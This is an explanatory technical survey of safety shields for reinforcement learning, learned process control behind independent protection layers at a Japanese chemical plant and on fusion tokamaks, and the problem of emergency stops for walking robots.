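The fighter jet's override systems have to work out in flight whether the jet can still recover. If there are few enough states, a program can work out beforehand whether a plant can recover from each one, and store the safe actions. The result is a shield, a safety filter computed from a logical specification and a model of the possible transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, with a hot water tank as one example.

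The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the inlet valve is open and stops when it is closed. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

A float switch that opens the valve at 20 litres and closes it at 80 would meet all these requirements. The reason to use a learned policy is that the heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance. The shield keeps the policy within the requirements while it searches for levels at which the heater uses less energy.

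### When the valve may move

Suppose the controller decides once a second and measures the level in whole litres, so the level must stay between 1 and 99.

Once the controller opens the valve, it must leave it open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6 litres. The controller may therefore open the valve only at 93 litres or below. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the level can fall by 3 litres, so the controller may close it only at 4 litres or above. Alshiekh and colleagues report these same two limits for their computed shield.

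Once the three seconds are over, the controller can reconsider every second, so the limits for leaving the valve alone are looser.

| Action | Worst case | Allowed at |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | Rises 6 litres in 3 seconds | 93 litres or below |
| Leave it open | Rises 2 litres in 1 second | 97 litres or below |
| Close the valve | Falls 3 litres in 3 seconds | 4 litres or above |
| Leave it closed | Falls 1 litre in 1 second | 2 litres or above |

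### From a written rule to a game

For a tank, a person can do this on paper. For larger problems a program does it, in four steps.

The engineer first writes the requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The level rules are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

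G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

which means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The method accepts only safety specifications, for which every violation becomes certain after a finite time. "The tank is eventually full" is not one, because no finite record can prove that it will never happen. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of how long the valve has been in its position and enters an error state when a rule is broken.

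The second input is an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do next, which needs no probabilities. With the valve open, the tank's level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres each second, and with the valve closed it stays the same or falls by 1 litre.

The program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. One player controls the valve, and the other, the environment, chooses any change in water level that the abstraction allows. The valve player wins if the game never reaches the error state. The game has 602 states, roughly a hundred levels for each of six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds).

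Finally, the program works backwards from failure to find the winning region, the set of states from which the valve player can avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does. The first round removes the states where every permitted action might lead to failure within a second. These are 98 and 99 litres if the valve still has to stay open, and 1 litre if it still has to stay closed. The second round removes the states from which the environment can force one of those, which are 96 and 97 litres with two compulsory open seconds left, and 2 litres with two compulsory closed seconds left. A third round removes nothing. By this count, the program removes only nine of the 594 states between 1 and 99 litres.

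The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow is in the winning region. This makes the winning region an invariant set, whatever policy chooses the actions. Unlike the pendulum's Lyapunov function, the winning region does not guarantee that the system will settle at a target.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the only action on the list is to leave it closed. A post-posed shield acts after the policy, leaving safe choices unchanged and replacing unsafe ones.

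A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield works with any policy, including one that is already trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. During training, though, the designer has to decide how to reward the agent when the shield replaces its action. The designer can either penalize the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. The second option does not discourage the agent from proposing the unsafe action again. Under either option, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

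### What the theorem assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and minimally interfering. Correctness means that no sequence of events the environment, the shield and the agent can produce breaks the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and with events so far could then cause a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

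As with Simplex, the guarantee holds whatever the policy does, but only if the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. If a faulty pressure regulator lets in 2.5 litres a second, a valve that opens at 93 litres can take the tank to 100.5. The game counts such cases as wins for the controller because the environment has behaved in a way the abstraction excludes. This convention is sensible for computing a shield, but the real tank can still overflow.

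Minimal interference makes this worse, because a shield that blocks as little as possible leaves no margin. If the level gauge reads one litre low, the shield will allow the valve to open at a true level of 94 litres, and the tank can reach 100. A designer who wants a margin has to build it into the abstraction, for example by allowing for an inflow of 3 litres a second, so that the valve can open only at 90 litres or below.

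### Learning speed with and without a shield

Shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy for the water tank, but the shielded agents found it significantly faster. Computing the shield took less than a second. In a simulation of a car learning to drive around a block, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score.

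Some of the extra speed came from learning about several actions at once. In two grid worlds, the agent ranked up to three actions and the shield took the first safe one, so the agent could learn about up to four actions from a single step. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not punished for unsafe ones found the best path.

Experiments like these are easy to get wrong. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published comparisons between safe and ordinary reinforcement learning. In some of these comparisons, the safe method had easier starting positions or was the only one whose settings were tuned. When the researchers corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

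### Whether agents come to depend on the override

Hamilton and colleagues then trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with ten random seeds for each set-up. They tested every agent with its override on and off. The overrides were Simplex switches and barrier-function filters rather than shields computed from temporal logic, but the agent's situation is much the same. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of Simplex switch.

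| Task | Interventions punished in training | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

They found that agents sometimes become dependent on the shield. Whether this happened varied with the random seed, even within one set-up, and it was less likely when the agent was punished for each intervention.

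A high success rate can hide an agent's dependence on the override. With a different type of Simplex switch, agents trained without punishment still docked in 83 per cent of two-dimensional runs after the switch was removed, but they broke the speed limits in about 155 of 230 time steps. Punished agents broke them about once per run. The worst method replaced the agent's action with the override's in the training record. One group of pendulum agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the override, but an average of 65 without it.

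The agents that performed well most consistently were trained without an override and punished for each violation. That is fine in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using an override and punishing the agent each time the override intervenes.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its agents learn both what to command and how long they can wait between commands. Removing the override shortened the average wait on all three test systems. On a cartpole, for example, it fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds. However, the experiment removed the punishment along with the override, so it doesn't show which of them had lengthened the waits.

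The policy's dependence on the shield does no harm as long as the shield is running and its abstraction is correct. It matters if a safety case counts the policy and the shield as two layers of protection, because a policy that relies on the shield to keep the water level within safe limits adds no protection if the shield fails.

### When zero risk blocks everything

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to failure, however unlikely that is. In Pac-Man, where a player collects dots in a maze while ghosts move about partly at random, almost any move might end in capture. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore gave the model probabilities, learned from watching the ghosts. Their shield computes each action's risk, meaning the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then plays as safely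 as possible. It permits the action if

δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. If the safest move carries a 2 per cent risk and δ is 0.5, the shield permits moves with a risk of up to 4 per cent.

In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four neither agent won a game, although the shielded one scored much higher. The shield looked ten steps ahead, too few to avoid being surrounded. Jansen and colleagues limited the horizon partly because errors in the learned ghost model accumulate, and partly because the probability of failure over unlimited time is often one.

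This design does not limit the total risk. Each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will be perfectly cautious afterwards, but the agent can take another permitted risk at the next step. An agent that takes a 5 per cent risk 15 times in a row fails more than half the time. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a power-management task with a failure limit of 1 per cent. A variant of this shield let an agent fail 48 per cent of the time, as often as with no shield.

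### Why a probabilistic shield can't be both safe and minimal

Heck and colleagues prove that the tank shield's two properties cannot both be guaranteed when safety is probabilistic. In their five-state counterexample, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the specification allows a 50 per cent chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room that is, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent.

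Suppose the agent is in the left room and reaches for the fatal door. Whether this is acceptable depends on what it would have done in the right room, which the shield never observes. A shield that allows the fatal doors in both rooms is unsafe, and one that blocks either door interferes with an acceptable policy.

The best available compromise is a safe shield that would become unsafe if it permitted any further policy. Heck and colleagues build towards one by adding choices from records of an agent's behaviour, one at a time. They keep each choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the safety limit. In a drone-delivery task with a 20 per cent limit, a classical shield permitted 21 per cent of a reckless agent's actions, while the constructed shield permitted 66 per cent and had a failure rate of exactly 20 per cent. Choices can also be added while the agent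 is running, but only between episodes, because updating the shield during an episode can permit an unsafe policy.

The agent can avoid the impossibility result by declaring its plans. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a budget, the probability of failure it is still allowed. With each action, the agent must declare a budget for each possible next state, and the average of these must not exceed its current budget. In the two-room example, the agent starts with 0.5, so it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. This allows each acceptable policy and rules out the unacceptable one.

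### Learned models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mainly aimed to shield an environment with unknown probabilities. They sample each action many times and compute a range that contains each true probability with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst values in these ranges. If an action never led to failure in 100 trials, the obvious estimate of its risk is zero, but the 95 per cent range for that one probability extends to 3.6 per cent. After 10,000 trials without a failure, it extends to 0.04 per cent.

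In the experiments, shields built on the obvious estimates often broke the safety limit when samples were few or moderate. Shields built on the ranges stayed within the limit but earned somewhat less reward, a gap that shrank as samples accumulated. With too few samples, the range-based method sometimes produced no shield. Each test used only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, so the proof supports these shields more strongly than the measurements do.

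The guarantee here depends on a weaker form of the tank's central assumption. No number of samples can show that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions exist or assume that every possible transition has at least some stated probability. The samples came from a simulator, so the guarantee also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Hidden states and large models

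The tank shield reads the level from a gauge. If the gauge can be wrong by 2 litres either way, the shield has to allow for every level within 2 litres of the reading, so it can open the valve only at readings of 91 or below and close it only at 6 or above. In larger problems, tracking all the possible states takes a lot of computation. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the problem into connected parts that share information and compute the parts of the shield in parallel. They report that this is faster and preserves the shield's properties.

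*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses a softer shield to handle noisy sensors. The shield multiplies the probability that the policy gives each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results. If a policy gives braking 60 per cent and steering 40 per cent, but braking is 50 per cent likely to be safe and steering 90 per cent, the shielded probabilities are about 45 per cent for braking and 55 per cent for steering. The agent can learn smoothly through this shield, but the shield rules out an action only if it is certain to be unsafe.

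A large model is manageable mainly when most of the environment is irrelevant to safety. The full model of one Pac-Man maze has about 10^50 states. Leaving out the dots, which affect only the score, reduces it to about 10^12, and Jansen and colleagues then computed the shield piece by piece. Their largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. The largest model Heck and colleagues used has 87,000 states.

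Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, say that reinforcement learning researchers have seldom used shields because convenient software was lacking and writing the models takes skill. Their library, TempestPy, connects shield computation to standard training tools. It can also replace probabilities with an adversary's choices, which gives a worst-case guarantee like the one for the tank. It generates the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds. For any other system, a person still has to write the model and a function that maps sensor readings to the model's states, and a mistake in either can invalidate the guarantee.

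## Chemical plant and fusion reactor: learned control behind independent protection

Chemical plants use one system to run the process and separate equipment to shut it down if something goes wrong, so a learned policy can take over some of the control without changing the protective equipment. The best-known example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Most of the information about it comes from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, which sells the learned controller, so the performance figures are the companies' own claims.

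The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. If the liquid level fluctuates, product quality can suffer. Steam and waste heat warm the column, and the plant saves money by using as much waste heat as it can. Rain or snow can change the temperature suddenly and upset the balance.

Conventional controllers already ran much of this process. The most common type, PID control, sets a valve using the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Advanced process control adds a model that predicts how the process will respond, and gives the PID loops their targets. Neither could manage two of the column's valves, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. The learned policy therefore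 replaced manual adjustment, which had no stability proof to lose. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company did not want to replace conventional loops that worked well.

### From the simulator to the valves

According to Yokogawa (2022), the team built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy on it with FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Purdum (2025), in *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, reports that the algorithm can build a robust policy in 30 trials.

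The engineers then checked the policy against records of past operation, including times when something went wrong. Next they gave it live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. For six months the operators entered the settings they accepted into the control system by hand. The policy moved the valves directly only after that period.

It ran for 35 days from 17 January 2022, and Sakura said that nobody had to take over and that every product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of.

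ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of tests. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the system used 40 per cent less steam than operators had used to hold the level in this column manually. The figure does not apply to the whole plant. Yokogawa also says that the same policy could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. But in a later case study, it says that a new version of the policy started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, the evidence for robustness is weaker than Yokogawa suggests.

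Rule-based limits restricted the policy. The plant's existing alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks (which prevent an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active, and the policy could not override any of these protections. Operators could also switch the policy off and return to normal operation, much as a Simplex system switches to its backup, except that a person makes the decision. The separate limits matter because training with penalties teaches a policy to avoid a boundary but doesn't make crossing it impossible. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, told Purdum that the policy has boundaries it cannot cross, but explained that the training enforces them with penalties.

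### How much the ordinary controller counts for

This arrangement follows from functional safety, the engineering discipline of making protective functions work when needed. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 applies it to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Both mainly cover equipment that moves a plant to a safe state, a condition in which it can be left without harm. For a distillation column, this usually means shutting off the heat. Some machines, such as walking robots, cannot reach a safe state by switching off.

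A typical protective function consists of a level sensor, a small dedicated computer and a valve that cuts off the steam. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. The standards grade such functions by safety integrity level (SIL). When demands are rare, the SIL depends on how often the function fails when needed.

| Level | Failures on demand | Reduction in accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
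| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Each level also requires a development process, stricter at higher levels, because no one can measure in advance how often a design mistake will cause a failure.

Plants usually have several independent protection layers, such as an operator who responds to an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Each layer must be able to prevent the accident alone, and must not share a cause of failure with the other layers or with the event that started the trouble. If the layers are truly independent, analysts can multiply their failure probabilities.

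The ordinary process controller counts for little in this calculation. IEC 61511 does not let designers assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it to the safety standard. If they count one of its functions as a protection layer, they can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The same limits apply to a loop with a complete Lyapunov proof and one that a technician tuned by trial and error. This is reasonable because a stability proof does not cover a jammed valve, a broken sensor or a crashed computer.

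The process industry therefore never based its safety case on the controller's stability proof, and it loses less than aviation when a learned policy takes over. However, a learned policy can increase how often the independent protection system has to act.

### What one demand a year does to the accident rate

The basic calculation is

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the protection fails on demand.

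Suppose the controller causes one demand on the protection every ten years, and the protection fails once in 100 demands. The plant then has 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years. If a learned controller causes one demand a year instead, the plant has 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one every 100 years. Accidents are ten times as frequent even though the protection is just as reliable.

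The designers could restore the original figure with protection that fails only once in 1,000 demands, or with another independent layer that fails once in ten. They could also put firm limits on the policy's commands so that it causes fewer demands. Such limits are usually the cheapest option, but they have to work when the policy is wrong.

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability that the protection is broken gives the accident rate only while demands are rare compared with tests of the protection. Suppose the protection develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and an annual test finds it. Each fault then lasts about half a year, so the protection is broken 1 per cent of the time. At ten demands a year, the multiplication gives an accident every ten years. The true rate is about one in 56 years, because the protection has to break before an accident can happen. This is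 why IEC 61508 rates a function by its failures per hour once demands exceed one a year.

Shared equipment is a more serious problem. If the policy and the automatic shutdown read the same level sensor, and a fault in that sensor causes one demand in ten, the shutdown will miss all of those demands. With one demand every ten years, and a shutdown that fails on 1% of the other demands, the accident rate is 0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year, or about one in 92 years. Sharing the sensor raises the accident rate about as much as using a controller that causes ten times as many demands.

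A learned policy can also place new kinds of demands on the protection systems. Plant staff at Yokkaichi said that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time, but the policy can. A hazard analysis that considers only one wrongly positioned valve at a time would miss the case in which the policy moves both to their worst positions. A single fault can now cause this, so engineers have to check that the shutdown system and relief valve can cope with it.

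It is hard to show that a learned controller rarely causes demands on the protection system. If a 35-day test produces none, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is still 31 a year. Four years without a demand would lower the limit to 0.75 a year. Showing a rate below one in ten years would take 30 years on one column, or less time on many similar ones. Sakura said in 2026 that the Yokkaichi system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. This is encouraging, but he did not give a count of demands. A fair comparison would also need the number of demands that operators caused when they set the valves by hand.

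### Later deployments

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several coordinated policies were controlling the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The company's statement, carried in Gas Processing News as *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), reports initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent in electricity. The companies were still evaluating the results in detail. As at Yokkaichi, they trained the policies on a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Gopalakrishnan also describes a trial at a Japanese brewery that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. He expects a typical project to take one to two years, far longer than the training itself.

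Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would be standard in its main plant control system from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, the learned policy now runs as a block inside the controller that runs the ordinary loops, and operators monitor it like a PID loop. This will make learned control much easier to install. However, one hardware fault could disable the policy and any alarms or interlocks in the same controller, so plants should not count those as independent layers of protection. The fault would not affect a separate safety system.

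Le Fil IA adds that, under the European Union's AI Act as amended in July 2026, a system that only optimises or automates a process is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Whether a learned valve controller counts as a safety component would therefore depend on each site's risk analysis.

### When the AI is the protection

Safety is harder to demonstrate if the learned component is part of the protective function itself. The policy at Yokkaichi can be wrong once a year and the plant's risk can still be tolerable, provided the protection is good enough. A learned shutdown function at SIL 2 may fail in at most one demand in 100, and engineers would need convincing evidence that it meets that limit. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little help, and advises against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above.

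*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) was the two standards bodies' first attempt to fill this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help design safety functions. The Yokkaichi chemical plant is an example of the second.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and have methods to achieve them. They do not yet have adequate methods for Class III. A large neural network would not normally be in Class I, because the existing standards call for engineers to trace software to its requirements. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but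 sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a product against it.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to set requirements. It covers the same three uses of AI and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The series has three parts, for requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples (Part 3). Work on Part 1 started in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

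Japan has had its own guidance for longer. Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) is already a second edition, and Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* says that it clarifies how an assessment of the AI fits into a conventional hazard analysis. The Yokogawa manager who proposed the Yokkaichi test and the JSR manager who agreed to it already knew each other from the committee that drew up this guidance. (JSR owned the plant until April 2022.)

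### One network for a whole set of loops

The learned policy at Yokkaichi took over a job that conventional control could not do, whereas the one on the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion device in Lausanne, replaced control loops that worked. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of hot plasma away from the walls. Researchers often stretch the plasma vertically to improve its performance, but this makes it unstable, so it moves further and further from the middle unless a controller pushes it back. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds.

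In the usual tokamak controller, one algorithm works out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, and separate loops control its position, current and shape. Engineers design these loops on a simplified linear model, which gives them margins they can calculate but not a proof for the full nonlinear plasma. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that replaced both the algorithm and the loops. The network took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. On the real machine it produced several plasma shapes, and in one test it held two separate plasmas at once.

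The team trained the network entirely in a simulator that calculates how the plasma and the coil currents affect each other. The simulator does not predict some properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, so the team varied these at random within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also knew that the simulator was unreliable in some conditions. They ended a run with a large penalty whenever the simulated plasma entered these conditions or broke an operating limit, such as a maximum coil current, and the network learned to stay where the simulator was reliable.

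As at Yokkaichi, though, nothing in the trained network prevents it from driving the real machine into a region that was penalised in training, and the paper contains no proof that it won't.

The experiment could tolerate this because a failure would do little harm. Conventional controllers formed each plasma and handed control to the network at a set time, and a TCV shot lasts only a few seconds. If the network lost control, the plasma would touch the wall, cool and lose its current, ending the shot. A small tokamak is built to survive this. The experiment therefore had something like the chemical plant's safe state, though the plasma would reach it on its own.

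In 2024, Tracey and colleagues improved the method, reporting shape errors up to 65 per cent smaller and training at least three times as fast in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. Groups in the United States and China have since adopted it. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work for the DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U tokamaks, including a 2026 demonstration in which Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues used a learned policy to hold a fixed plasma shape on DIII-D. Some of the other work is still limited to simulation, such as a study of plasma shaping in a model of EXL-50U calibrated with experiments.

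Learned control of this kind is still experimental even on TCV, where it began. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping in new experiments there, with more flexibility than the usual planning tools, but leaves routine operation to future work.

Losing control of the plasma will be more damaging in larger reactors. ITER, under construction in France, is designed for a plasma current of 15 million amperes, compared with about one million at most on TCV. If a plasma that size collapses suddenly, the heat and magnetic forces can damage the machine. ITER's designers have therefore separated its interlocks from its plasma control, as chemical plants do, and added a system that fires frozen pellets into a failing plasma to spread out the heat. Cutting the power to the control coils would not protect the reactor, because the plasma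 would drift into the wall.

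## Walking robots: when switching off is not safe

Like ITER's plasma, a robot standing on two legs stays in place only while a controller keeps working. An industrial arm can cut power to its motors and let its brakes hold it still, but a humanoid that cuts power falls, possibly onto someone. Neural networks now do much of the balancing, so an emergency stop that keeps the robot upright depends on a component with no proof of stability.

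### What the balance models guaranteed

A robot is statically stable if it could freeze at any moment and stay upright. *Falling Robots* notes that this requires at least three legs, or two legs with very large feet. A walking robot that always keeps three feet on the ground, with its weight between them, can use an ordinary power-off stop. Robots that trot, run or walk on two legs give up static stability, so they cannot rely on such a stop.

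To control them, engineers simplified the robot to a single mass at a constant height h on weightless legs, a model called the linear inverted pendulum. The ground's push acts at one point under the foot, the centre of pressure p. If x is the horizontal position of the mass, then

d²x/dt² = (g/h)(x − p)

so the mass accelerates away from the centre of pressure. Write k for √(g/h) and v for the speed of the mass. The combination ξ = x + v/k then obeys

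dξ/dt = k(ξ − p).

Engineers call ξ the capture point. If it lies under the foot, the robot can move its centre of pressure there, and its mass comes to rest above that point. If ξ lies beyond the foot, the ankle cannot stop it from moving farther away, and the robot has to take a step.

For a small humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres up, k is about 3.7 per second. If its foot extends 10 centimetres forward, it can absorb a push that sets it moving at up to 0.37 metres per second without stepping. To stop from 1 metre per second, it must place a foot 27 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. From 3 metres per second the distance is 80 centimetres, which is too far for its legs, so it needs several steps. Once the capture point is past the toe, the gap between them at least doubles every 0.19 seconds until the robot steps.

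An older criterion, the zero-moment point, only requires the centre of pressure to stay inside the edges of the foot. This guarantees that the foot will not tip, but the robot can still fall, because its capture point can keep moving away from the foot while the foot stays flat. Model-predictive control, which the drone racers also used, plans the forces on the feet a fraction of a second ahead and updates the plan many times a second. If each plan must end with the capture point under a foot, an engineer can prove that a workable plan now ensures another one at the next update.

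That proof covers a point mass on flat ground that never slips. It leaves out swinging arms, loose gravel and weak motors. Humanoids with analytic controllers fell repeatedly at the finals of DARPA's rescue-robot contest in 2015. With these controllers, engineers could still inspect the planned footsteps and forces, and calculate how close the model was to falling. A network that maps sensor readings directly to joint commands produces no such plan.

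### Walking learned in simulation

Among walking robots, the early successes with learned policies were on four-legged machines. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a network in simulation that let their robot ANYmal move 25 per cent faster than its previous record and get up after a fall. A year later, ANYmal walked through mud, snow and running water using a network trained only on rigid simulated ground. In 2022, it climbed 120 metres on an Alpine path in 31 minutes without falling, four minutes faster than the time suggested for hikers.

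*STRIDE* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the standard approach for legged robots. Developers train a policy on thousands of simulated robots at once and randomise properties such as friction and mass, as the drone developers did. They no longer have to decide in advance when each foot will touch the ground. Learning on the real robot avoids the simulator's errors, but a humanoid falls often while it learns, and each fall wears down the hardware.

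The best humanoid robots can now walk for several minutes without falling. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid climbed and descended stairs successfully in all ten runs each way, and separately walked for four minutes over stairs and flat ground without a fall. In *ReLoco* (2026), the Tiangong 3.0 robot walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes without a fall, and ran on a treadmill at up to 9.3 kilometres an hour. In a further 47 attempts, apparently meant to knock the robot over, it fell 34 times with its policy still active, stayed up five times, and triggered its hardware protection eight times.

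Harder ground still causes failures. In *RPL* (2026), a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, completed six of ten runs over a course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones. Two runs failed on the stones, one on the stairs and one because of the 2-kilogram load the robot was carrying.

These tests are too short to establish a low fall rate. At 95 per cent confidence, ten minutes without a fall is consistent with as many as 18 falls an hour. To show fewer than one fall per 1,000 hours, a developer would need about 3,000 hours without one. Simulation can't easily replace the missing hours of real testing. In *Hiking in the Wild*, a comparison policy trained without special treatment of stair edges succeeded in 99.82 per cent of simulated descents but only six of ten real ones.

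### What a stop button does to a biped

Machinery standards define three ways to stop.

| Stop category | What happens | Industrial arm | Biped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motor power goes off at once | Brakes stop the arm and hold it | Collapses or topples |
| 1 | The machine slows under control, then power goes off | Stops on its path, then the brakes hold it | Comes to a stand, then falls |
| 2 | The machine slows under control and power stays on | Holds its position | Stands while its balance controller works |

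The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1, which excludes category 2, the only one that leaves a biped standing. The restriction is sensible because a misbehaving controller may be the reason someone pressed the button. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes the same rule for a robot arm. The arm's emergency stop always ends with the power off, and only its less urgent "protective stop" can leave the power on.

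Brakes that lock the leg joints would keep the robot upright only if it was nearly still with its weight over its feet. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall that starts from a 5-degree lean hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second. Bending the knees would soften the impact, but Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that led someone to press the stop button.

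### Substitutes for switching off

Keeping people out of reach is the easiest substitute to verify. Safety standards commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so they would cover about 2 metres during the 1.2-second fall. Adding the robot's height gives a separation of at least 3.7 metres, before allowing for outstretched arms, detection delay or the robot's own movement. A conventional scanner can enforce this distance without relying on the learned policy. But this keeps people out of a circle of more than 40 square metres, and many companies want humanoids specifically to work beside people.

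Energy limits are easy to check, but a falling adult-sized humanoid cannot meet the existing ones. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules. ISO's 2016 guidance for robot arms that touch people sets limits of a few joules at most. Padding would spread the impact over a longer time and a larger area, and engineers could measure the resulting force on a test dummy, but only for the falls they test.

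A category 1 stop would be workable if the robot could sit or kneel under control, because it could safely lose power once it was down. If the robot starts from a standstill on a flat floor and moves slowly, an engineer can verify the movement by calculating that the centre of mass stays above the feet throughout. But a walking robot has to stop first, and it needs working motors and sensors both to stop and to lower itself.

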